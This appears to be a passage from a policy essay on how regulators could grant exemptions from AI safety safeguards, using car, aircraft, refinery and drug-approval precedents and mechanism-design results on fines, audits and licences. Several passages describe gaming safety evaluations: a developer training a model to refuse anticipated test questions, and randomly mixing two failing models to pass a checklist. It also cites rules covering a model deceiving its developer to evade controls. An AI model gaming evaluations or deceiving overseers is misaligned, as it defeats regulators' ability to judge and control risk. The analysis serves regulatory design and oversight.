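NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* requires equal-safety applications to include the results of any tests in which the vehicle failed the standard, along with tests that show its overall safety. AI regulators could copy this rule directly. For self-driving vehicles, NHTSA also suggests that applicants describe how far the system has driven and list any incidents that caused death or injury. It encourages applicants to submit a safety case and the results of any outside assessments, but does not require them to.

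In July 2026, NHTSA granted an exemption to Zoox, an Amazon-owned company that makes a robotaxi without a steering wheel. According to NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, the exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes, and runs until 31 July 2028. Zoox argued that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard, and NHTSA agreed.

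The regulator was more confident about the equipment than about the driving. The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the vehicle's systems clearly exceeded the standards' requirements. But he wanted to be sure the driving software would work properly, so NHTSA attached reporting duties to the exemption and can withdraw it. That same month, Zoox had recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA has detailed standards for brakes but none yet for self-driving software, so on the software it was in much the same position as an AI regulator.

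It at least has accident statistics to compare with. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a robotaxi's rate was no higher, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. At 50,000 miles a year each, 105 vehicles would take nearly half a century to drive that far. If Zoox added its full allowance of 2,500 vehicles at the start of each year, it would take about 18 months, so the exemption could produce the evidence before it expired. In *Comments of the R Street Institute in RFC on Zoox Petition*, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, similarly urged NHTSA to use exemptions to collect safety data from real roads in a controlled way.

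This works because car accidents are common enough to count and each one does limited damage. An AI regulator can also count small harms, such as bad medical advice. But it cannot wait for enough AI-assisted epidemics to calculate a rate, and there is no population of "compliant" AI models whose record could serve as a baseline.

Other applicants gave up before NHTSA decided. Ford applied in July 2021 for an exemption from parts of seven standards. NHTSA asked for public comments a year later, and Ford withdrew in February 2023, according to NHTSA's *Ford Motor Company* (2023). General Motors (GM) applied in January 2018, waited 15 months for NHTSA to reach the comment stage, and withdrew in 2020, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which wants agencies to use waivers more freely for AI. GM's driverless-car company, Cruise, then sought an exemption for a different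 vehicle. It never received one, according to Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*.

It is hard to learn much about the equal-safety test from these withdrawals, because the applications may have been weak or the companies may have lost interest while they waited. If an AI regulator published its provisional view whenever an applicant withdrew, later applicants and the public would be better informed.

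The wording of the test also matters. For truck safety waivers of up to three months, the law quoted by OpenJurist requires only that the waiver be "likely" to keep safety at least as high as it would be without the waiver. A regulator that thought this 60% probable could presumably grant the waiver. That may be acceptable for a short trucking waiver, but it would be a strange standard for waiving a biological weapons safeguard.

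### The Boeing 737 MAX 7

Under its general rules on exemptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks applicants to explain why an exemption would not adversely affect safety, or how it would provide at least as much safety as the rule. Boeing had to meet this test in late 2023, when it wanted the FAA to certify its new 737 MAX 7 airliner with a known defect.

The defect was in the system that keeps ice off the engines. If pilots left it on for more than about five minutes in dry air, it could overheat the engine's air inlet, and pieces might break off and hit the aircraft. Other 737 MAX models already in service had the same defect, and in August 2023 the FAA ordered their pilots to switch the system off in time. Boeing proposed to rely on the same instruction for the MAX 7 until the end of May 2026, while it designed a permanent repair.

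Boeing argued that the 737 MAX had flown more than 6.5 million hours without any report of parts coming off for this reason. Even that record, far longer than any new AI model has before its release, is too short to show that the failure is rare enough. Aviation engineers normally aim to keep a failure that could destroy an aircraft below about one in a billion flight hours. After 6.5 million hours without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 2.2 million, a limit some 460 times too high. To show that the rate is closer to one in a billion, they need to understand the mechanism and calculate how often each part of it will fail.

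They could do that here because they knew which part overheated and what would happen if it did. The least predictable factor was whether the pilot would remember to turn off a switch. AI developers often lack both a long operating record and a clear understanding of how their systems fail. They release new models every few months, so a good safety record may belong to a model that hardly anyone still uses. And nobody can break a language model down into parts with known failure rates.

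Boeing withdrew its exemption request in late January 2024 and said it would repair the system before certification. Earlier that month, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and Senator Tammy Duckworth had urged the FAA to refuse the exemption. The panel had nothing to do with the engines, but the blowout gave people a new reason to doubt Boeing's work, and much of Boeing's evidence rested on its own analysis. An AI developer that asked for an exemption shortly after an embarrassing safety failure would probably face the same difficulty, and reasonably so, since the regulator would be relying on its competence and candour.

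### Small refineries and hardship

Fuel policy shows how a hardship standard can work over many applications. American refiners must blend biofuels into their petrol and diesel or buy credits from companies that do. A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to exempt it because of "disproportionate economic hardship". The EPA consults the Department of Energy, which scores each refinery partly on financial information the refinery provides.

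Refineries treat this information as confidential because competitors could use it. For years the EPA published little more than the total number of exemptions. Biofuel producers, who lost sales whenever the EPA granted one, could not check whether a particular refinery was really struggling.

The EPA's published totals show how quickly decisions can change. It granted 7 of 14 petitions for the 2015 fuel year, 19 of 20 for 2016, and 35 of 37 for 2017. It also granted 31 for 2018, but in April 2022 it reconsidered and denied all 31. Two months later it denied 69 more petitions from various years. In August 2025 it decided 175 petitions. It granted 63 in full, granted half of the relief in 77, denied 28, and found 7 ineligible.

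The EPA's idea of hardship changed, while the refineries' finances surely did not change that much. In 2022 the EPA reasoned that all refiners recover the cost of credits by charging more for fuel, so the programme could not cause any of them disproportionate hardship. Under that theory the details of a refinery's accounts hardly mattered. By 2025 the EPA had gone back to relying on the Department of Energy's scores. The White House had changed parties in 2021 and 2025, but politics was not the only cause. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the EPA had been too strict, and in 2024 another threw out most of the 2022 denials.

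Refineries also filed more than twice as many petitions for 2017 as for 2015. Easier grants may have attracted them, although credit prices also rose. An AI developer that saw its competitors win exemptions would have an obvious reason to apply.

A wrongly exempted refinery mostly shifts costs onto other companies, so the country could tolerate these reversals. If an AI regulator exempted a model for two years and then changed its mind, the model might already have been copied. A frontier developer would also find it unusually easy to claim hardship. NHTSA lets small car makers cite "loss of market" as a hardship, and any AI company forced to delay a release could say that its rivals were gaining customers.

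A regulator could reasonably give a developer in financial hardship more time to file a report or finish other paperwork. But hardship is a poor reason to let a developer release a possibly dangerous model without its safeguards, because a lack of money doesn't reduce the risk to the people the model might hurt.

### The case for allowing no exemptions

Some people would prefer limits from which no developer can win an exemption. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, written into law and built into the chips. He compares them with government limits on nuclear technology and human bioengineering. He is concerned about AI that could escape human control, and a regulator that wrongly exempted such a system might have no chance to correct the mistake.

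The invented example shows how this argument depends on the stakes. The regulator starts with four low-risk applicants for every high-risk one, and suppose it has a test that every low-risk model passes. With $300m of harm at stake, it needs a little over six low-risk applicants for every high-risk one before a grant is worthwhile, so the test is good enough if fewer than 64% of high-risk models also pass. At $3bn, no more than about 5% can pass, and at $30bn, no more than about one in 190. A developer would struggle to show that a test was this reliable, especially because there are few known catastrophic models to try it on. If no available test is good enough, an honest regulator will refuse every application, and it might as well announce this in advance to save everyone the expense of the application process.

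A flat refusal also protects the regulator from pressure. The EPA's record suggests that once officials can excuse companies, their decisions will depend partly on who is in charge. Compute caps are easier to enforce because officials only have to count operations.

ICLE argues the opposite. It warns that early rules for a new technology can forbid harmless uses while missing harmful ones, and recommends that agencies grant waivers and learn from the results. Its model is commercial spaceflight, where Congress barred most passenger safety rules until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred, so that the industry could gain experience first. That was a sensible experiment with passengers who chose to fly after receiving a written warning about the risks, but the victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would not have agreed to take part.

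ICLE's point about badly drawn rules is stronger. *Certified Safe* favours strict licensing, but lists among its main difficulties that a compute threshold may cover safe models. Without exemptions, those models stay subject to the rule. Their developers will then lobby for a higher threshold, as France and Germany did on behalf of their own companies, and a higher threshold also excludes any dangerous model that falls below it. A rule with no exceptions may therefore protect people less than a lower threshold with strict conditions for exemption.

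The two sides can agree about some cases. A regulator might judge that at most one in 1,000 weather models could help anybody cause a catastrophe. Even with $30bn at stake, that risk is low enough to justify exempting them all. Because this judgment rests on the kind of model and not on any particular developer's evidence, the regulator could write the exclusion into the rule and spare developers an application. General-purpose models near the frontier are harder, because knowing the kind of model isn't enough to decide the case and the regulator would have to rely on the developer's tests. Refusing all exemptions from safeguards against catastrophe is easiest to defend for these models.

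## How rules can make truthful reporting the applicant's best choice

In the invented example, low-risk and high-risk developers both apply for an exemption and describe their models as safe, because a false description has no consequences for them. A regulator can change this by checking claims and punishing false ones. Economists and statisticians have worked out how much checking and punishment this would take, and when no amount would be enough.

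### When a false claim stops paying

Suppose a high-risk developer claims that its model is low-risk. With probability x, the regulator sees through the claim, refuses the exemption and fines the developer F, in millions of dollars. Otherwise the developer gets the exemption and saves $50m. If it had told the truth, it would have received neither an exemption nor a fine. So lying does not pay when

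50 × (1 − x) − F × x ≤ 0

which means that x must be at least 50/(50 + F).

The regulator would have to catch 98% of false claims if the fine were $1m, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, but only 10% if the fine were $450m. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models, which is $450m for a company with a turnover of $15bn.

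The formula assumes that the developer can pay the fine. A start-up with $20m cannot lose more than that, however large the fine, so the regulator would have to catch 71% of false claims to deter it. The formula also assumes that the regulator finds out before the exemption begins. If it finds out halfway through, the developer has already saved $25m, and a fine smaller than that would not deter it even if discovery were certain.

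Very large fines can also deter honest developers, because the regulator's tests sometimes wrongly flag low-risk models. If this happens with probability y, developers of low-risk models face the same calculation as a developer who lies, and they won't apply once y reaches 50/(50 + F). At a fine of $450m, a 10% chance of a false alarm is enough to deter them.

The regulator therefore needs a fine that frightens high-risk developers and that low-risk developers can live with. Suppose its test flags 60% of high-risk models and 5% of low-risk ones. Any fine between about $33m and $950m will then separate them. Here is how three different fines would turn out, ignoring the cost of the test and treating a fine as money that changes hands, not as a loss to society:

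| Fine | Who applies | Average result for society, per developer |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | Both kinds | +$10.4m |
| $450m | Low-risk only | +$30.4m |
| $2bn | Nobody | $0 |

At $1m, high-risk developers apply anyway, and four in ten of them are approved. At $450m, they don't apply, and society gains nearly all of the $32m that perfect information would bring.

A poor test makes the range of workable fines much narrower. If it flags 20% of high-risk models and 15% of low-risk ones, and a developer's safeguard costs $50m, only fines between $200m and $283m work. For a developer whose safeguard costs $100m, the range would be $400m to $567m. No single fine would suit both, so the regulator would also need a good idea of what the exemption is worth to each developer.

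These fines fall on anyone whose model the test flags, including honest developers who were unlucky. A court might reasonably want proof that the developer knew its report was false. Suppose the regulator can prove this for a quarter of the high-risk models it flags, and never for a low-risk one. The smallest fine that deters liars then rises from $33m to $133m, but developers of low-risk models would never have to pay it. But requiring proof also gives developers a reason not to find out how dangerous their models are.

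### What a menu can and cannot do

The revelation principle, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* traces to work by Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson in the 1970s, limits how much a cleverer application process can help a regulator get honest answers. Suppose that a complicated procedure, with negotiations and deadlines, ends with every low-risk developer exempt and every high-risk developer using the safeguard. The regulator could get the same result by asking each developer on a form how risky its model is and promising whatever the procedure would have given a developer of that kind. If a developer could gain by lying on the form, it could also have gained by imitating the other kind of developer in the original procedure, and we assumed that no developer did so.

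The principle is most useful for showing when honest answers are out of reach, because if no form of this sort can get them, no more elaborate procedure will. It also depends on the regulator keeping its promise, since other developers would admit nothing after a regulator used one developer's admission to act against that developer's other products.

In the invented example, a form alone cannot separate low-risk developers from high-risk ones. Each answer would give the developer some chance of an exemption at some price. A 60% chance at a price of $10m is worth $20m to both kinds of developer. Every other combination is also worth the same to both, so both would choose the same answer. The regulator must therefore offer a menu that includes something worse for high-risk developers, such as an audit they would probably fail or a bill for the harm their models do.

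The economist Roland Fryer proposed a menu of this kind in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2026. He complained that current AI rules put similar burdens on every company, so regulators learn nothing from them about which companies are dangerous. He would let each company choose between two tracks. The first combines light duties with full access for a certified auditor. The second has no audit but imposes strict liability, meaning the company would pay for the harm it caused even if it had not been careless. An audit would be a small burden for a safe company but would ruin a dangerous one that posed as safe, so the dangerous company would choose liability.

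In the example, the liability track makes an exemption procedure unnecessary as long as the developer can pay for all the harm it causes. A high-risk developer would expect to pay $300m for harm, so it would buy the $50m safeguard without being ordered to. A low-risk developer would expect to pay $10m, so it would skip the safeguard, which is also the best outcome for society.

But the $300m is the expected harm from a one-in-1,000 chance of a $300bn disaster. A developer with only $15bn to lose would expect to pay $15m, so it would take the risk rather than spend $50m on the safeguard. It would need at least $50bn at stake before the safeguard was worth buying. Some technology companies are normally worth far more than that, but perhaps not after their product has caused a catastrophe. The rule would also fail to sort developers by risk if the audit cost more than $0.5m, because a low-risk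 developer with $15bn to lose would expect to pay only that much under the liability track and would choose it as well.

Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers could pay. Like the developer, an insurer would be unable to pay in full for a $300bn disaster, and it would have no record of similar disasters to use in setting a premium. Some harms also cannot be compensated, or are hard to trace to a particular model. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, expect liability to restrain firms when an innovation is small in scale and its harms are clearly identified. They count advanced AI among the innovations whose consequences are difficult to reverse.

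Liability also does not deter a developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless, because that developer never expects to be held liable. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that taxes on harm fail for a similar reason when the regulator cannot observe what developers expect.

The obvious fix is to keep the safeguard compulsory on the liability track. That track then resembles the ordinary rule, and the audit track becomes an exemption with an inspection. The deterrence condition applies to that exemption as before. Fryer's menu is a good way to think about smaller harms that companies can pay for. For catastrophes, the menu depends almost entirely on the auditor. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that under several American proposals for private oversight, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations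 that certify them.

### Pricing an exemption against test results

A regulator can also deter bluffers without fines by charging a high enough application fee. With the better of the two tests above, a high-risk developer has a 40% chance of saving $50m, so applying is worth $20m to it. A low-risk developer has a 95% chance, so applying is worth $47.5m. If the fee were between those two amounts, only low-risk developers would apply.

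*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for drug approval. In its example, a company pays $10m for a clinical trial that a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100m, a company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5m on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1bn, the company would gain $40m on average from the same trial. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs passed 80% of the time, more than half of the approved drugs would be useless.

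An applicant cannot expect to profit from a bluff if the chance of passing falsely is no greater than the cost of trying divided by the profit from success. For the $1bn drug, that limit is 1%. Bates and colleagues apply the rule to simplified versions of American drug approval, assuming that trials cost $50m. If a drug must succeed in two trials, a placebo is approved about once in 1,600 attempts, and submitting one loses money on average even if approval would bring $10bn. If one success in two trials is enough, a placebo is approved nearly 5% of the time, and with the same $10bn at stake its maker gains an average of $444m.

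Tests on an AI model can cost much less than clinical trials, so a developer whose model doesn't qualify for an exemption risks less money by applying anyway. If a set of evaluations costs $1m and the exemption saves $50m, the regulator can tolerate a false-pass rate of at most 2%. If the exemption also lets the developer release its model months earlier and is worth $1bn, the limit falls to 0.1%. A regulator whose tests wrongly pass models more often than that could charge a fee, or make the exemption less valuable by limiting how long it lasts or how many people can use the model.

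It could also make the exemption's value depend on how strong the evidence is. Bates and colleagues describe a licence that caps the applicant's profit according to its test results. The regulator sets the caps so that an applicant that ought to fail would on average receive no more than it paid to enter. Here is an invented case with an entry cost of $1m:

| Test result | Chance for a high-risk model | Chance for a low-risk model | Value of the licence |
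|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 80% | $30m |
| Mixed | 18% | 15% | $2m |
| Bad | 80% | 5% | $0 |

A high-risk developer would receive $0.96m on average, slightly less than its entry cost, while a low-risk developer would receive $24.3m. The licence is worth the entry cost multiplied by a score that averages no more than 1 if the applicant ought to fail. Statisticians call such a score an "e-value".

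The regulator does not need to know how many applicants are high-risk. In the invented example it knows that one in five is, but no actual regulator has such a figure for frontier models. Bates and colleagues prove that their kind of licence gives the best guarantee when the regulator has no idea of this number. They reason that if bluffing is at all profitable and nearly all potential applicants are bluffers, approvals will do more harm than good. But if bluffing is never profitable, the worst that can happen is that nobody applies.

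Developers often test a model repeatedly, which ordinary statistics handle badly. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests, and its developer can stop as soon as it passes. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, work out which licences still deter bluffers that can stop testing whenever they like. One version pays at milestones. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, which starts at 1 and is designed so that a model that ought to fail has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 and a 2% chance of ever reaching 50. If entry cost $1m, the regulator could offer benefits worth $5m when the score reached 10 and a further $25m when it reached 50. A bluffer would expect at most $0.5m from each milestone, or $1m in total, which is no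 more than it paid to enter.

This works only if the regulator sees every test and the model stays the same throughout. If the developer retrains the model halfway, the earlier tests were of a different model.

A more serious problem for AI is that the false-pass rate in these calculations covers only passes that happen by chance. Bates and colleagues state that the applicant in their model has no hidden way to influence the result. A drug company cannot make a placebo do well in a properly run trial, but an AI developer could anticipate the regulator's questions and train a dangerous model to refuse them. The regulator would have to know how often a dangerous model passes when its developer is trying to cheat, which could be far more often than it would pass by luck.

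### How two failing models can pass together

Some rules cannot sort developers perfectly, even with perfect statistics. Sorting is perfect when every developer that meets the requirement chooses to enter the market and every other developer chooses to stay out. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* shows when a regulator that can only observe a model's outputs could achieve this. A model's "evidence distribution", as the paper calls it, is the probability of each possible test result. Perfect sorting is possible if and only if the distributions that fail the requirement form a closed, convex set.

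Here, "convex" means that any random mixture of failing models also fails. "Closed" means that if failing models can come as close as you like to some result, a model with exactly that result must fail too.

It is surprisingly easy to write a rule that is not convex. Suppose a developer can win an exemption if its service gives harmful answers to fewer than 10% of dangerous biology questions and fewer than 10% of dangerous hacking questions. It has two models, and both fail. But it could answer each question with a model chosen at random:

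| Service | Harmful answers, biology | Harmful answers, hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 16% | Fails |
| Model B | 16% | 2% | Fails |
| A or B at random | 9% | 9% | Passes |

If people ask equally many questions of each kind, the mixture gives just as many harmful answers as either model would alone. The developer has passed without making anything safer. (If it sent all the biology questions to A and all the hacking questions to B, the service really would be safer, and the regulator should be pleased.)

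The theorem follows from how averages work. If a licence's value depends on a single test result, a service that chooses between two models at random will earn, on average, an amount between what the two models would earn with that licence. If neither model could recover its entry cost, the mixture couldn't either. So if the rule counts both models as failing and the mixture as passing, the regulator can't design a licence that attracts the mixture without also attracting at least one of the failing models. Conversely, if the failing distributions form a closed, convex set, the regulator can always draw a straight line between that set and any passing model, and use the line to design a licence that is profitable only on the passing side.

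The paper tests this in a simulation with three forbidden patterns of results. A developer mixed all three equally. A regulator that compared the results with each pattern separately granted a licence, while a regulator that also treated every mixture of the patterns as forbidden did not.

Checklists often have this weakness because a model fails if it fails any one item. Even if each item defines a convex set of failures, the combined set usually isn't convex, so a mixture of failures can pass. An exemption rule with separate limits for biology, hacking and other dangers would be open to the same trick.

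The paper suggests some solutions, each with a drawback. The regulator could treat all mixtures of failing models as failing, but it would also have to reject an honest developer whose single model scored 9% on both items, since the two services look identical from outside. Or it could replace the checklist with a weighted average and require, say, an average below 9%. That would exclude models A and B and their mixture, but it would allow a model that gave no harmful biology answers and 17% harmful hacking answers. An average cannot guarantee a minimum standard for each danger, which is often the reason for using a checklist.

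The theorem applies to regulators that see only outputs. A regulator that can inspect the developer's systems could insist on testing each model separately and use a digital fingerprint to confirm which model answers the public's questions, so the result is partly an argument for giving regulators better access. The theorem is also far from practical use, because the paper's experiments used simulated developers and a classifier of bird photographs, and the theory assumes that developers know their own test distributions and maximise profit.

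### Whom to check when checks are expensive

If fines are large, the regulator can deter lying without checking every application. Suppose a thorough check costs $5m and always reveals the truth. With a fine of $450m, checking a random 10% of applications is enough to deter every applicant from lying, at an average cost of $0.5m per application. If a check reveals a high-risk model only 60% of the time, the regulator has to check one application in six.

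The regulator must also keep checking applications after the policy has succeeded. Once high-risk developers stop applying, every check will confirm that the applicant was honest, and the finance ministry will ask why the regulator spends $5m on each check. But if the regulator stops, high-risk developers will apply again and claim to be low-risk. A law that fixed the proportion of applications to check would protect the regulator from pressure to stop.

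Sometimes the regulator cannot fine applicants, and has to choose between them. It might, for instance, let a single developer try out an unproven alternative to a required safeguard. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study how to award a single prize when every applicant wants it and the only weapon against lying is a costly check. (They note that the usual revelation principle does not cover games with such checks, and prove a similar result for their own.)

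Under the best rule, the regulator names a favoured applicant and a threshold. Each applicant reports how much society would gain if it won, and the regulator subtracts the cost of checking that applicant. If nobody except the favoured applicant has a figure above the threshold, the favoured applicant wins without a check. Otherwise, the regulator checks the applicant with the highest figure and awards it the prize if its claim is true. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a claim that must be exaggerated to win will be checked and rejected. The regulator also saves money by not checking when the claims are too modest to justify the cost.

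Ben-Porath and colleagues find that an applicant is more likely to be the favoured one if it is expensive to check. That makes sense when applicants can't affect the cost of checking, as may be true of towns that want a hospital. But an AI developer can influence how hard its systems are to inspect, so favouring developers that are expensive to check would reward secrecy. The regulator also shouldn't grant exemptions without checking when the average applicant would do harm. In the invented example, exempting an unexamined applicant costs society $18m on average, so no developer should be favoured.

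Checks may also come only after the decision. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) considers a regulator that learns the truth after awarding a prize and can then take back only part of its value. If the regulator chooses the highest claim, every applicant makes the highest possible claim and the winner is effectively random. To keep applicants honest, the regulator has to give those with modest claims a decent chance of winning too. If it can take back 60% of the prize from a liar, an honest applicant needs at least 40% of the most promising applicant's chance of winning.

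Suppose the regulator learns a model's true risk only when the exemption ends, and can then recover 60% of the $50m that the developer saved. A high-risk developer can keep $20m by lying. To make honesty equally attractive, the regulator would have to exempt 40% of the developers that openly declare their models high-risk. In this example, that policy is better than refusing everyone because it earns society $12m per applicant, but no legislature would or should accept it.

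Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk rule out payments, but a regulator with a budget could instead give a developer $20m towards the safeguard if it admitted needing one. That would encourage the same honesty without allowing the release of any dangerous models, although paying companies to declare their products dangerous would probably attract some false declarations. Leniency for developers that report their own violations uses the same idea, since it leaves them better off confessing than staying silent. An even cheaper approach is to check applicants' claims before granting an exemption, when the regulator can still withhold all of it.

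### Competition and candour

In the cases so far, the regulator could check what applicants say. But much of what developers tell officials is impossible to check, such as a prediction about how a new kind of model will affect society. Callander and Li argue that competition can make this problem worse, even though more companies means more experts to consult.

In this model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, already dominates the existing market, and the others earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology. If it does, the firm with the best product takes the whole market. All the firms know how good the products are, but the regulator does not, and the firms can tell it anything they like.

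The newcomers have nothing to lose, so any newcomer that expects to win the new market will recommend approval, whether or not the technology is good for society. The regulator learns little from such advice. It learns more from the incumbent's support, because the incumbent has a profitable business to protect and will recommend approval only if the new technology would earn it more. But if a rival will win the new market, the incumbent will oppose the technology however beneficial it is. As the number of firms grows, the incumbent is less likely to be the winner, and so less likely to recommend approval. For a regulator that cares mainly about avoiding harm, the chance that it approves anything then falls towards zero.

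Callander and Li use the example of FM radio in the 1930s. RCA, which dominated AM broadcasting, told the American regulator that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. Officials could not test these claims and restricted FM for years.

An AI regulator considering an exemption for a new class of models might face something similar. A young company with no other product would praise the exemption, and an established company would warn against it if the change favoured its rivals. The regulator should take the established company's support more seriously than its opposition. The theory applies less well to a request about a single model, because such requests usually come with test results, and Callander and Li consider only claims without hard evidence. They also assume that firms stay silent when no decision would benefit them. If those firms told the truth instead,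 the regulator could learn everything.

One remedy Callander and Li suggest is delaying competition in the new market. An incumbent that knew it would have the market to itself at first would be more willing to admit that a technology was good. For frontier AI, that would mean rewarding candour with a temporary monopoly, which seems worse than having the regulator pay for tests.

### Developers that would rather not know

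If a regulator punishes only lies and exempts any developer that knows of no danger, a developer can gain by not testing its model. Suppose a developer does not yet know whether its model is low-risk and, like the regulator, puts the chance at 80%. It could find out with a $2m test. If it skips the test, it can truthfully say that it knows of no danger, get the exemption and save $50m. If it runs the test and reports the result honestly, it has an 80% chance of saving $50m, so its expected gain after paying for the test is $38m, or $12m less. For society, however, the test would turn an average loss of $18m into an average gain of $30m.

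Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, examine a similar problem in product safety. Their opening example is the American paint maker Sherwin-Williams. A California court ordered the company to pay for the dangers of lead paint, ruling that it knew, or should have known, about them decades earlier. In their model, a firm starts with a private estimate of the chance that its product is dangerous. It can spend money to investigate further before deciding whether to launch or abandon the product. The regulator can penalise the firm only if the product does damage, and the largest possible penalty is smaller than the damage.

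Even if the regulator always imposes the largest penalty, the firm investigates too little before it launches. It saves money by stopping early, and society bears most of the harm if launching was a mistake. This can happen even when a product's benefit to society exceeds the firm's profit.

Poggi and Strulovici's solution is to reduce the penalty for firms that gathered stronger evidence of safety before launch. A firm that launched with little evidence would pay the maximum, while one that investigated thoroughly but was unlucky would pay less. The regulator does not have to ask firms in advance how risky they think their products are. Under this arrangement, the firms most suspicious of their own products at the start always investigate the most.

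That last result depends on penalising firms only after damage. Poggi and Strulovici give an example in which the regulator can instead charge a firm at launch, whether or not damage follows, and the dangerous firm launches with less evidence than the safe one. An AI regulator that charged less for exemptions backed by more evidence therefore could not assume that the riskiest developers would gather the most evidence. But waiting for damage before penalising a developer would be too late if the damage were an epidemic.

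An exemption procedure has an advantage over a court because the developer has to come to the regulator first. The regulator can name the tests it wants and refuse any applicant that has not run them. In the example, the developer would then choose between running the test, which is worth $38m to it, and not applying, which is worth nothing. It would still be tempted to lie about a bad result, so the fine would have to satisfy the deterrence condition. But the regulator can only name tests for dangers it has thought of. It needs developers to look for the others on their own initiative, and they will be more willing to do so if they lose less by reporting a danger themselves than by having somebody else report it.

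## Information the regulator gets outside the application

An applicant chooses what goes into its application, so it can leave out a test the model failed, an accident during training, or an engineer's objection. A regulator can look for such facts elsewhere by demanding documents, requiring every developer to report certain events, protecting employees who come forward, and reducing penalties for developers that admit their mistakes.

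In the invented example, the regulator starts out 80% sure that a model is low-risk and needs to be about 86% sure before it grants an exemption. Suppose it receives outside warnings about 30% of high-risk models and 2% of low-risk ones. After a warning, the chance that the model is low-risk falls to 21%, so the regulator should refuse. If it hears nothing, the chance rises only to 85%, which is too low. Hearing nothing would be enough for an exemption only if at least 37% of high-risk models led to a warning. No regulator knows this percentage for frontier AI, so the absence of warnings is weak evidence that a model is low-risk.

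### Demanding documents and access

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act (official text as of July 2026) lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for their answers.

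This power is well suited to exposing selective testing, which can mislead officials even when everything the developer writes is true. The Commission could ask for every biology test the developer ran, including tests of earlier versions. The developer would then have to hand over the failures or risk a fine for an incomplete answer. But if officials ask only about biology, the developer doesn't have to mention that the model is good at hacking.

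Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

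Some developers did not receive a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Conversations are quicker than formal requests, but under Article 91 the warning about fines comes with a formal request, so a developer may risk less by misleading officials in a meeting. A regulator considering an exemption should therefore get the important answers in writing, through a formal request.

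It is also unclear how binding the first requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and Article 91 requires providers to answer. But Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv reports that a company that ignored one would risk a fine for not answering only after a second request. A company with something to hide could use this to gain time. A regulator can remove that advantage by refusing to consider the company's application until it has answered.

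If documents are not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to examine the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what it can ask for, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and train its model to answer them.

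A successful rebuttal may weaken these powers. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model either to check compliance when documents are insufficient or to investigate the risks of models with systemic risk. Once the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the model is no longer in that class, so the second purpose no longer seems to apply. The Commission could still check compliance with the provider's remaining duties, but it would have a stronger legal basis for examining the model before accepting the rebuttal.

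The regulator also needs staff to do this work. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. According to etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not rely solely on what providers tell it.

### Reports that developers must file

The Commission can ask good questions only if it has some idea what to look for, but a reporting duty can alert it to problems it did not suspect. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

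SB 53 sets short deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

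This leaves a large gap for exemptions. The developer in the short safety case above wanted to use ordinary commercial security for its model. If thieves had stolen its previous model a year earlier and not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer probably would not have had to report the theft under SB 53, even though a regulator would want to know about it before anything else.

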